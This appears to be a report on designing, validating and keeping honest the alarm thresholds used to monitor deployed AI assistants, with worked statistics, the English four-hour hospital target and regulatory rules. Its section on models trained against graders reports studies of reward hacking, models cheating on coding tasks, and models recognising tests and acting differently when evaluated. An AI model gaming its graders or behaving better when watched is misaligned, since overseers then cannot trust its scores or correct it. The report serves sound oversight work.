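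Hindsight also made these analyses look better in other ways. The researchers already knew which drug and reaction to examine, whereas regulators in 2000 were watching thousands of combinations. Ross and colleagues used company data that had become available through litigation. Neither analysis corrected its significance level for repeated looks at the data. An alarm in 2000 might not have led to a withdrawal, because many experts then believed that naproxen, the comparison drug in the largest trial, protected the heart and so made rofecoxib look worse than it was.

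Jeffrey Brown and colleagues (2007) dealt with part of the problem by including drugs that should not set off an alarm. They ran MaxSPRT on old records from nine health plans, testing five known harms, including rofecoxib's, and two control drug-event pairs with no known link. The test detected four of the five harms after 13 to 39 months and raised no alarm for either control. But two controls without an alarm are very weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the true rate could still be as high as 78%, with 95% confidence.

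For the invented service, a fair replay would cover every release in the past few years, harmful or not. Before starting, the team would fix the grader, the alarm limits and the definition of an incident. During the replay, the rule would receive each label only at the point when it would have arrived. An incident used to design the rule cannot count as a test of it. Even then, the results will be imprecise. A rule that catches six of eight known incidents could have a true recall anywhere between 35% and 97%.

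The lead time should also leave room for the investigation. Suppose a sycophancy metric had raised an alarm about GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025, the day the rollout finished. An analyst with two working days to investigate would have reported by the end of Tuesday, April 29, a day after OpenAI began its full rollback. Freezing the rollout that Friday would have been too late to protect many people. The rule would have improved on OpenAI's response only with a faster investigation or a slower rollout.

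The start of an incident may also be unclear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's executives received strange emails in March 2025 from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. If the harm began then, an alarm on April 25 was about a month late.

### Inject regressions of known size

Because real incidents are few, operators can create artificial ones. The simplest method is to alter the data that reach the chart. The invented service would relabel 100 of a version's 50,000 daily graded responses from answers to refusals to imitate a rise of 0.2 percentage points in refusals. The team can repeat this on many past days with rises of different sizes to find the smallest rise that its rule detects reliably.

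The team learns most from the results by comparing them with its calculations. If sampling error is the only source of variation, a true rise of 0.5 points should cross the one-day rollback limit of 0.42 points about 80% of the time. If only half of the injected rises cross it, labels may be arriving late, the system may be assigning some responses to the wrong version, or the difference between the groups may vary more from day to day than the team assumed.

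Altered labels do not test the grader, so staff can insert whole conversations whose correct labels they know, without revealing which ones they are. If the grader flags 160 of 200 inserted cases of emotional reliance, its recall on them is 80%, plus or minus about 5.5 points. Invented conversations tend to be more obvious than real ones, so the team should base some cases on real conversations, with the users' consent, and include borderline cases.

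It can also run a deliberately worsened model through the entire process, from the grader to the person who would order the rollback. This model should answer only stored prompts or simulated users.

### Follow up users

The team at the invented service has to contact users to learn whether a flag corresponds to harm in their lives. It could invite flagged and unflagged users to answer questions about loneliness, time with friends and their ability to cope without the assistant, and ask again three months later. Suppose 15% of flagged users get markedly worse, compared with 10% of unflagged users who spend as much time on the service. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team needs about 680 completed surveys per group. If people drop out as often as they did in the OpenAI–MIT study, the team must recruit almost 1,800 per group.

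Only 55% of flagged users are reliant, so the comparison underestimates the difference for them. If the other 45% do no worse than unflagged users, a 5-point gap for all flagged users means a gap of about 9 points for the reliant ones.

To estimate how many cases the grader misses, the team should oversample unflagged users whose scores fell just short of a flag, then weight the results to match the full population. Only about one unflagged user in 3,300 is reliant, so 1,000 interviews with a random sample would probably find none. The sample should also include teenagers and older people. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers evaluate AI against an imagined typical adult, and a link found in that group may not hold for others.

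To learn whether a new version causes reliance, the team can survey users of both versions, but this takes a large sample when reliance is rare. Detecting a rise in reliance from 0.15% to 0.18% of users would take about 287,000 completed surveys per version. The team can focus on people at higher risk if it selects them based on their behavior before the launch, so that the new version can't affect who is sampled. If 5% of the heaviest users were already reliant and the new version raised this to 6%, about 8,100 surveys per version would be enough to detect the change.

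No survey is large enough to measure the assistant's effect on the gravest outcomes, such as suicide. At the US suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 of the service's 10 million users would die by suicide each year even without the assistant. Chance alone would move that number by about 37 a year in either direction, so 20 deaths caused by the assistant would not show up in the total. The company has to learn about such harm from individual cases.

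Privacy limits all of this work. To protect users, Phang and colleagues had software label conversations without anyone reading them, and kept only the labels. Sharma and colleagues analyzed conversations one at a time, so they could not see what happened to a user later. To study trends over a year, they had to use conversations that people had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The rated conversations may overrepresent problems.

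These are reasonable protections, but they make it harder to rescore old conversations with a new grader or to connect a flag with later harm. A company can ask some users for permission to keep their conversations and contact them again. Phang and colleagues believe users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to join. Users who consent may be less isolated or less distressed than those who decline, so the team should compare the two groups' usage and flag rates before applying the results to everyone.

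### Record what happened after each alarm

The easiest test is to record what each investigation finds. At five alarms a week, the hypothetical service will have 260 results in a year. If 78 of the alarms were real, the rule's precision is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 36%. To estimate recall, the team also has to record harms it discovered in other ways and fully investigate a few randomly chosen releases that raised no alarm.

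An alarm that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. Suppose 20 releases set off alarms, and investigators confirm that six were faulty and roll them back within a day. If the log records only whether users were later harmed, all 20 alarms may look false, and a manager could conclude that the rule is useless and relax it. If someone refits the threshold to this data, high readings will appear safe because the company always acted on them.

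The team should therefore record separately whether the behavior had changed and whether users were harmed. After a rollback, it can determine whether the behavior had changed by running the withdrawn version on stored prompts and comparing its replies with those of the old version. To estimate the harm avoided, it can multiply the increase in harmful replies per conversation by the number of conversations the faulty version would have handled. This estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that such replies hurt people, so the team should not report it as a count of people saved.

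A staged rollback can provide direct evidence of harm. If the company needs ten days to move everyone back for technical reasons, it can randomize the order within groups of similar users. Users moved on the last day will have had nine more days of exposure than those moved on the first, and any difference in their outcomes estimates the faulty version's effect. This works for harms that appear within days, such as abandoned tasks after refusals. When the suspected harm is grave, the company should move everyone back as fast as it can and accept that it will never know exactly how much harm it prevented.

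## Keep the metric from being gamed

A metric that tracked harm when the team validated it can stop doing so once managers reward staff for improving it or a training process optimizes for it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in British monetary policy, and wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and the resulting loss of meaning is called *Goodharting*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

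### Four ways a metric loses its meaning

*Regressional* Goodhart affects any team that selects on a noisy score, because the best score is usually partly luck. Suppose the invented service trains ten candidate versions whose true refusal rates vary around 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. It grades about 20,000 responses from each, which adds a sampling error of 0.1 points. The lowest measured rate will average 1.78%, but that version's true rate will average 1.89%. After launch, refusals will seem to rise by 0.11 points even though the model hasn't changed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest form to beat, by using Bayesian statistics to discount the score for noise, which here means halving the apparent gain. The team can also measure the winner again on fresh data and use only that result as its baseline.

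In *extremal* Goodhart, a team pushes the score beyond the range in which it tracked harm. Among ordinary versions of an assistant, the one that encourages attachment least may well be the best for users. But the easiest way to get the rate of replies that encourage attachment close to zero may be to make the assistant turn cold whenever someone mentions being lonely, and the team could not have learned this from data on ordinary versions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. If very large errors are common enough, pushing the score to an extreme can do harm; otherwise, it might only stop helping.

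*Causal* Goodhart results from changing something that accompanies the harm without causing it. If loneliness leads people both to rely on the assistant and to have long sessions, a one-hour limit will shorten sessions without reducing the loneliness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a grader may learn to favor length, and choosing answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

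*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people who set the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A product team with a bonus for low refusals could likewise train the assistant to give vague answers that the grader does not count as refusals. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a sufficiently capable AI agent might go further and produce work that is harder to evaluate, degrading the evaluation faster than people could improve it.

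### Gaming the threshold itself

A company can also stay under a threshold by changing how it applies the threshold, sometimes without meaning to. The simplest way is to change the denominator. Suppose a service refuses 2,500 of 100,000 harmless requests, a rate of 2.5%. If it starts counting 25,000 greetings as requests, the rate falls to 2.0%, although it still refuses the same 2,500 requests.

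Retuning the grader can have the same effect, even when the new grader is better. Suppose the number of emotionally reliant users rises from 15,000 to 18,000 in the same week that engineers raise the grader's specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%. The flagged share falls from 0.22% to 0.19%, so the dashboard shows an improvement. A retuned grader may also be worse than it looks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a grader until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of cases. On the full set, it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

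A team can also get around a limit by splitting a release. A change that raises refusals by 0.3 points would exceed the service's harm margin of 0.2, but three releases adding 0.1 each would all stay within it.

Resetting the baseline after every release allows this to continue indefinitely. Suppose ten successive versions each raise the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the team compares each one with the version before it. After a week of data on the first version, the 98.3% interval for the difference would typically run from 0.02 to 0.18 points. The new version is clearly worse, but it passes because the whole interval is below the margin. The team then centers its control chart on the new rate, which it must do for the chart to detect the next change. After ten releases, all of which passed, the refusal rate has risen from 2.0% to 3.0%. This increase is five times the margin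 and adds 1,000 refusals a day in the graded sample.

To stop this *baseline creep*, the team needs a second limit, measured from a fixed reference version. With a cumulative margin of 0.3 points, the third release would fail, because the team could not show that the total rise was smaller than 0.3. Last year's refusal rate isn't directly comparable with today's, because it came from last year's requests and perhaps an older grader. The team therefore has to keep the reference version running, give it a sample of current requests, and grade its replies together with the new release's. Some increases will be worth accepting, for example if the model has become much safer with harmful requests. A senior manager can then move the reference, provided the decision is explicit.

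Tightening the limit after every improvement would create a different problem by discouraging large improvements. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output. Factory managers learned to exceed their targets only slightly, because a very good year would make the next year's target harder to meet.

### The English four-hour target

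England's target for hospital emergency departments shows what can happen when a threshold carries penalties. From 2003 the government expected hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 90% of emergency patients within four hours, and around the end of 2004 it raised the figure to 98%. Chief executives whose hospitals failed on key targets risked losing their jobs, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments.

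More patients also began to leave just before the deadline. In a sample of 15 hospital trusts, the share of patients who left in the last 20 minutes before the four-hour mark rose from 4.7% in 2003 to 8.4% in 2006. HSJ's *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es* later found the same pattern at some of the hospitals that did best on the target.

Bevan and Hood describe outright gaming by some hospitals. Some drafted in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. To meet a related 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. Imperfect memory of waiting times is unlikely to explain the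 whole gap.

Researchers disagree about whether patients gained. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013 and reached a more favorable conclusion. They found a very large spike in departures at four hours, but estimated that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 19 minutes (21 in the version published in 2023) and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%.

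Gruber and colleagues had no data from before the target and no comparison hospitals, so they inferred what would have happened without it from the pattern of waiting times well away from the four-hour mark. Their result depends on the assumption that the patients hospitals hurried out before the deadline were typical of those who would otherwise have left after it. Checks on characteristics such as age supported this, but the records may omit other differences. Gruber and colleagues doubt that false recording explains the spike, because 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12 and could have avoided the penalties with a little more false recording. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where Hoe and Stoye worked, concludes that the target served patients well when hospitals were broadly meeting it.

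Both accounts may be right, since a hospital can distort some decisions to meet a target and still treat patients sooner. Evidence of gaming is therefore a reason to check outcomes, but it does not prove that a threshold has failed.

The government also lowered the target from 98% to 95% in 2010, and hospitals last met the 95% standard nationally in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that NHS England has set lower interim targets several times since 2023, most recently 85% by 2028–29. Performance in 2025–26 was 74.9%. Because the 95% standard remains in the NHS constitution, anyone can still see how far hospitals are from it. A company that overwrites its old baseline makes that comparison impossible.

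A second National Audit Office document, *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, reports that the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since before the COVID-19 pandemic. The four-hour figure has improved since 2022–23, but under that measure a five-hour wait and a fifteen-hour wait count as the same failure. A threshold metric needs a second metric alongside it that tracks the worst cases.

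### Models trained against a grader

Training puts a measure under much heavier pressure, because it tries many responses and reinforces those that score best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual result, in which the score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. Retraining the grader on new human feedback slows this, but helps less each time. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained against a grader of their reasoning got almost perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from style.

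Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that the same problem can arise without training on the grader, when people or software select among a model's outputs or repeatedly revise its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic prompt editor that found that a grader favored certain keywords and had the model open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. Engineers who edit a system prompt until the safety dashboard improves are doing something similar by hand.

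Good scores in one setting may also not carry over to another. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when working as agents.

Models can often tell when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance, and the newest commercial model from each company did best. Models that recognize a test may not behave differently because of it, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and behavior as separate questions.

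Evidence on the second question is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made the model act covertly more often. Kaplan cites another study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Kaplan also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

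For the invented service, the risk that the model recognizes a test applies mainly to offline tests. The refusal and reliance rates come from real conversations, so there is no test to recognize. The drift score is more exposed because it uses the same 200 questions every day. The team could make the test look more like ordinary use by replacing some of the questions each quarter or by replaying real conversations, as Deployment Simulation does.

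### OpenAI's mental health figures

In October 2025, OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence that an update had improved ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. The table converts the automated scores into failures so that readers can compare all three.

| Area | Failures on the automated test | Fall on the automated test | Fall found by clinicians | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
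| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 42% | 80% |

The first row looks like Goodharting, because automated compliance rose from 27% to 92% while clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides more than to help people.

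But the figures use different baselines. The automated test and the estimate for real use compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, on a separate set of 677 replies. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model did, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement even if the automated grading were perfect.

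The choice of test cases also favored the new model. OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A test built from one model's faults would score that model much lower than another model with just as many, but different, faults. In the table, the automated test shows a much larger improvement than the other evidence only in these two areas, where the tests were new. For suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had tested for longer, the three results are much closer.

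Disagreement among clinicians would also shrink the improvement they found. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of replies at random. Two of them would then agree 74.5% of the time, within the 71–77% that OpenAI reported. If undesired replies truly fell from 50% to 10%, an 80% drop, the clinicians' labels would show a fall from 50% to 22%, only a 56% drop.

The gap is therefore consistent with gaming but does not prove it. To test for gaming, OpenAI could give both GPT-5 versions the same new prompts, written by people who had not seen the guides, and have the grader and clinicians judge the same replies with the version hidden. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard measure of over-optimization as the gap between the score from the grader used in training and the score from a grader not used in training.

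The most useful figure would be the share of replies rejected by clinicians that the grader passes. If that share rose from 10% for the August replies to 40% for the October ones, the new model's bad replies would be much harder for the grader to catch. A difference in writing style could cause this by accident, so OpenAI would also need to test a copy of the model trained without the grader. If the grader passed a much smaller share of that copy's bad replies, training against the grader would be the likely cause.

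### Defenses and what they cost

The most direct defense is to keep some measures out of both training and release decisions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score replies while optimizing a model's prompt, and the stronger GPT-5 for most of its final measurements. But two graders from the same company may miss the same problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that combining several graders reduces but does not eliminate over-optimization, and calls for evidence independent of both the model and its judge.

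A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with use. If the invented service used one to choose among its ten candidate versions, luck would inflate the winner's score on that measure too, so the service should use it only to check the version it has already chosen. If the check reveals a danger to users, the team has to fix the fault, even though the test cases involved can then no longer serve as held-out ones. It has to move those cases into its regular tests and write new held-out cases to replace them.

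Human audits reveal errors that graders share. In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting-time data at 41 English hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An AI company can have outside clinicians label 400 replies to difficult prompts each month, enough to estimate a failure rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points. With two clinicians per reply and five minutes for each label, this takes about 67 hours. Rotating the reviewers and prompts makes it harder to train a model to suit them but also adds variation between months, so some prompts should stay the same for comparison.

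Pairing metrics exposes the obvious shortcut, so the service tracks replies to harmful requests alongside refusals of harmless ones. It could also pair the share of users flagged as reliant with the share of distressed users who say the assistant helped them. The second share would probably fall if the assistant turned cold to discourage reliance. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring a pass on every dimension so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. Each added requirement will block some good releases, and a model can still fail in ways that neither metric in a pair detects. Vague answers, for example, are neither refusals nor dangerous, so the service would also need people to rate how useful the answers are.

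The company should also separate the people who ship a model from those who measure it. This slows releases, and a separate team will know less about the product. The separation achieves little if both teams answer to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date. Bevan and Hood note that Soviet supervisors went along with factories' gaming because their own superiors judged them on the same figures. The measuring team therefore needs its own budget and a way to report to the board.

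### How much to keep secret

Bevan and Hood recommend making assessment less predictable, because managers who know exactly what inspectors will measure, and when, can prepare for it. They believe publishing hospital results in real time made gaming worse. But a secret threshold is hard to defend, since outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it or changed it after seeing the results.

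An AI company's employees are the people best placed to game a refusal limit, and they usually know the limit anyway. Hiding it from the public would give little protection and make the company much less accountable. Secrecy is easier to justify when outsiders can exploit a number. For example, if a service announced how many suspicious requests trigger an account review, attackers would stay just below that number.

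The invented service could publish its definitions, harm margins and decision rules but keep its test prompts and audit dates confidential. Published prompts can end up in training data, and staff can prepare for an audit if they know its date. An outside auditor could inspect the confidential material, and the service could release prompts once it stopped using them. Some distortion would remain. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that certain forms are unavoidable because of the nature of metrics.

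## Write the threshold down and keep it under review

The *threshold record* is a document of about one page that lists the choices described so far, from what counts as a refusal to how much worse a missed harm is than a needless rollback. Without it, staff who have to defend a rollback a year later must reconstruct their reasons from memory, and critics have no written record to check.

### A record for the refusal rate

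The table shows a completed record for the invented service. The dates and version numbers are also invented, but the statistical entries follow from the service's earlier figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric version | Refusals of harmless requests; definition 3, grader 7 |
| Baseline period | April 6 to October 4, 2026: average 2.0%, standard deviation 0.06 percentage points after removing the weekly cycle |
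| Alarm rule | Overall rate outside 1.82% to 2.18%, or a CUSUM alarm (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
| Expected false alarms | Just under two a year from the charts; at most one needless freeze per 40 harmless releases |
| Smallest detectable change | Charts: a rise of 0.11 points in about five days. Rollback rule, with 80% probability: 0.5 points after one day, 0.31 after seven |
| Harm margin | 0.2 points above the holdback group; 0.3 above the fixed reference version |
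| Cost assumptions | A missed harmful version is 4 times as bad as a needless rollback (plausible range 2 to 10) |
| Action | Freeze if the new version is clearly worse; roll back if the difference reaches 0.42 points after one day, 0.33 after three or 0.28 after seven |
| Owner | Safety manager, outside the product team |
| Review date | April 5, 2027, or earlier if the model, grader or user population changes |
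| Known weaknesses | Misses vague answers and rises in small language groups; error rates allow only for sampling; slow to roll back rises just above the margin |

A critic can test each entry separately. For instance, if 60% of refused users get an answer on a second attempt, the 0.2-point margin allows one extra request in 1,250 to go unanswered. The range of cost ratios puts the cutoff for a rollback between a 9% and a 33% chance of harm, and the safety manager decides when the estimate falls within that range.

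The last weakness is that a version can exceed the margin without being rolled back quickly. If a version raises refusals by 0.25 points, which is over the margin, the measured difference has only about a one in five chance of reaching a rollback limit within the week. The rollout will almost certainly freeze, though, and when the freeze expires, the default is to return everyone to the old version. Users of the new version therefore get the extra refusals for up to about ten days.

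### Why the date matters

The team has to complete the record before it sees any results. Suppose the difference after a week is 0.29 points, so a rollback is due. If a manager who has seen that figure raises the margin from 0.20 to 0.25, the limit rises to 0.33 and the version stays deployed. A margin of 0.25 might be reasonable, but the person choosing it should not know that it will prevent a rollback.

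The company can prove when it wrote the record by giving an outside auditor a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code does not reveal the contents, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different code.

### Overrides

No rule can cover every case, and if the record allows no exceptions, managers will be tempted to change the threshold instead. In the invented service, staff on duty can always be more cautious than the record requires, but only the chief executive or a named deputy can be less cautious. Whoever makes such an exception signs an entry giving the measurements, the action that was due, the action taken, the reason, any objections from staff and an expiry date.

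The entry should also include a result that would show the override was a mistake. For example, the executive might keep the new version for 14 days even though its refusal rate on harmless requests is 0.35 points higher, because the old version has a security flaw that engineers are still repairing. The override would be a mistake if the repair was not ready by then or if refusals had risen further.

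The company should count its overrides. If the executive has blocked three of the last four rollbacks, either the threshold is too strict or the executive is disregarding it. Checking what happened to users after each override should help the company tell which is true.

### Legitimate and convenient recalibration

Alarm limits have to change when a metric's ordinary variation does, but a new model is no reason to relax the harm margin.

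A new grader can require changes to both the baseline and the margin. Suppose a better grader finds refusals that the old one missed, and measures a refusal rate of 2.3% on conversations where the old grader measured 2.0%. If neither grader makes many false flags, the new one detects 15% more of the real refusals. The team should raise the baseline to 2.3% and the margin from 0.20 to 0.23 points. The larger margin allows the same number of actual refusals as before, because the new grader detects more of them.

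If the user population changes, the team should first recalculate the rate with fixed shares of each kind of request. It can move the baseline if the new mix explains the change, but it should investigate any rise that remains after this adjustment. A new model gets a new chart average only after it passes its comparison, and the fixed reference version stays in place to prevent baseline creep.

When a team changes thresholds for its own convenience, it usually does so after an unwelcome alarm. The service can guard against this by banning changes while an alarm is open and requiring someone outside the team to approve any change. The team should also run the old and new thresholds on the past year's data, and it must record any confirmed fault that the new ones would have missed.

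### What the law requires

The numbers in the following rules concern deadlines, catastrophes and break reminders, and none of the rules sets an acceptable refusal rate, drift score or share of emotionally reliant users.

| Rule | Number in the rule | Must the company set its own? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (monitoring) | None | Not explicitly; it needs a monitoring plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (serious incidents) | Reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days | No |
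| EU code of practice | Reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Yes, for systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage; deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours | Yes, for catastrophic capabilities |
| California SB 243 | A break reminder every three hours for minors | No |
| FDA change control plans | None | Yes, for each planned change |
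| FDA request for comment, 2025 | None | No |

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

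Article 73 also affects rollbacks. Providers must take corrective action after an incident, but during an investigation they must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could hinder later study of the causes. A company that rolls back should therefore keep a working copy of the withdrawn version, with its prompts, filters and logs.

A general-purpose assistant is not automatically high-risk, and the high-risk rules have been delayed. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the main requirements now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting.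 The wording leaves some doubt about those incident-reporting dates, because the postponed sections are outside the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73.

A separate duty already covers the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the code's schedule: a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

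The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to requiring a threshold record. Under the code, companies define measurable risk tiers, justify them, and add a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, if a company's forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and its limit is 15 bad replies per 100,000, it should set its forecast cutoff no higher than 10 per 100,000. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own risk tolerance but have to define it in advance, so they cannot adjust it to suit a launch.

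However, the code is mainly about catastrophic misuse, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It does not cover refusals of harmless requests, and it would probably cover emotional reliance only if the company identified that as a systemic risk.

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, also concentrates on catastrophes. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and to review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could adopt the same rule for its behavioral thresholds.

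SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, addresses harms that are more common. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law sets no threshold for this number, and a doubling would be hard to interpret because it could mean that more users were in danger or that the operator had become better at recognizing them.

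The closest equivalent to a threshold fixed in advance is the *predetermined change control plan* used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the plan, the maker of an AI medical device describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as the results meet the criteria. The company proposes the criteria, but the FDA reviews them before anyone knows the results.

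The FDA has been less definite about monitoring after release. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in use, including what should trigger a closer evaluation and how companies should respond. The request proposed no requirements. Dolin and colleagues note that earlier FDA guidelines emphasized statistically valid monitoring of medical software.

### Proposals for incident rules

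Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and record how many occur. Companies would also set a target for the average time to detect an incident, with a consequence for missing it, such as an external audit. They would recalibrate their thresholds regularly, perhaps monthly or quarterly, and after changes to the model or its safety filters. Staff would validate each recalibration and log it in records that reveal any tampering.

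A fixed schedule makes it harder for a company to recalibrate in order to silence an inconvenient alarm. But monthly recalibration can cause baseline creep, so it is safe only if the company also compares the model with a fixed reference version. The log doesn't record false negatives, so the company has to estimate them by injecting regressions and counting how many go undetected. The proposal lets each company set its own tolerances.

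*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines when an incident should prompt an international response. Its eight criteria include whether AI contributed to the harm, how severe the harm is and whether it crosses borders. An incident is escalated even before anyone is hurt if a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, its weights are stolen or control over it is lost. Of ten test incidents, five met the criteria for escalation, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded.

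The most relevant of the ten concerned psychological harm from chatbots, including OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation was severe enough to escalate, so Gomez and colleagues grouped the conversations and escalated the group. Yet they report that the harm did not reach the required severity in any category of their scale. The result therefore depended partly on judgment, and they were testing criteria they had designed.

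Their broader argument is persuasive. Incident laws assume an event with a beginning and an end, but emotional reliance is a *standing condition*, their term for one that affects many people all the time. If its presence alone triggered escalation, the escalation would never stop. They propose agreeing on definitions of such harms, monitoring them continuously, and escalating when the rate rises abnormally or crosses a set level. Otherwise, they warn, each developer will set its own baseline.

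Gomez and colleagues cite European rules on computer failures at banks, whose thresholds include incidents that affect more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. In the invented service, a rise in emotional reliance from 15,000 to 18,000 people would fall far below both. Regulators would therefore need separate thresholds for harms that are rare but lasting.

### What companies publish

Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed what 11 AI companies say publicly about monitoring their models after release. Eight clearly described bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and six clearly described monitoring outputs. About half mentioned a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The companies may do more internally than they disclose, but an outsider who knows that a company monitors its model still doesn't know what result would make it act.

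The table compares what an outsider would need with examples of what OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

| Needed to check a threshold | Published so far |
|---|---|
| Reliability of the labels | OpenAI reported how often clinicians agreed about replies, but not about which users were emotionally reliant |
| Baseline and its variation | OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users, without a series over time |
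| Sample size | Scores for GPT-Live-1, without the number of prompts |
| Threshold and its justification | A statement that GPT-6.1 Astra missed "the bar", without the bar |
| Past alarms and overrides | Accounts of the GPT-4o and Claude Code faults, without a count of all alarms or overrides |

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is a partial exception. Its August 2025 risk framework set a limit for release on MASK, a public test of honesty: the model had to be dishonest less than half the time. Outsiders can run that test themselves, so they can check whether a model meets the limit, though not whether 50% is the right place for it.

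A small sample of conversations is weak evidence that a model rarely fails. The European Commission's code requires companies to give regulators at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If all five replies are acceptable, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. Regulators can request more samples, and would need them to show that the rate is lower.

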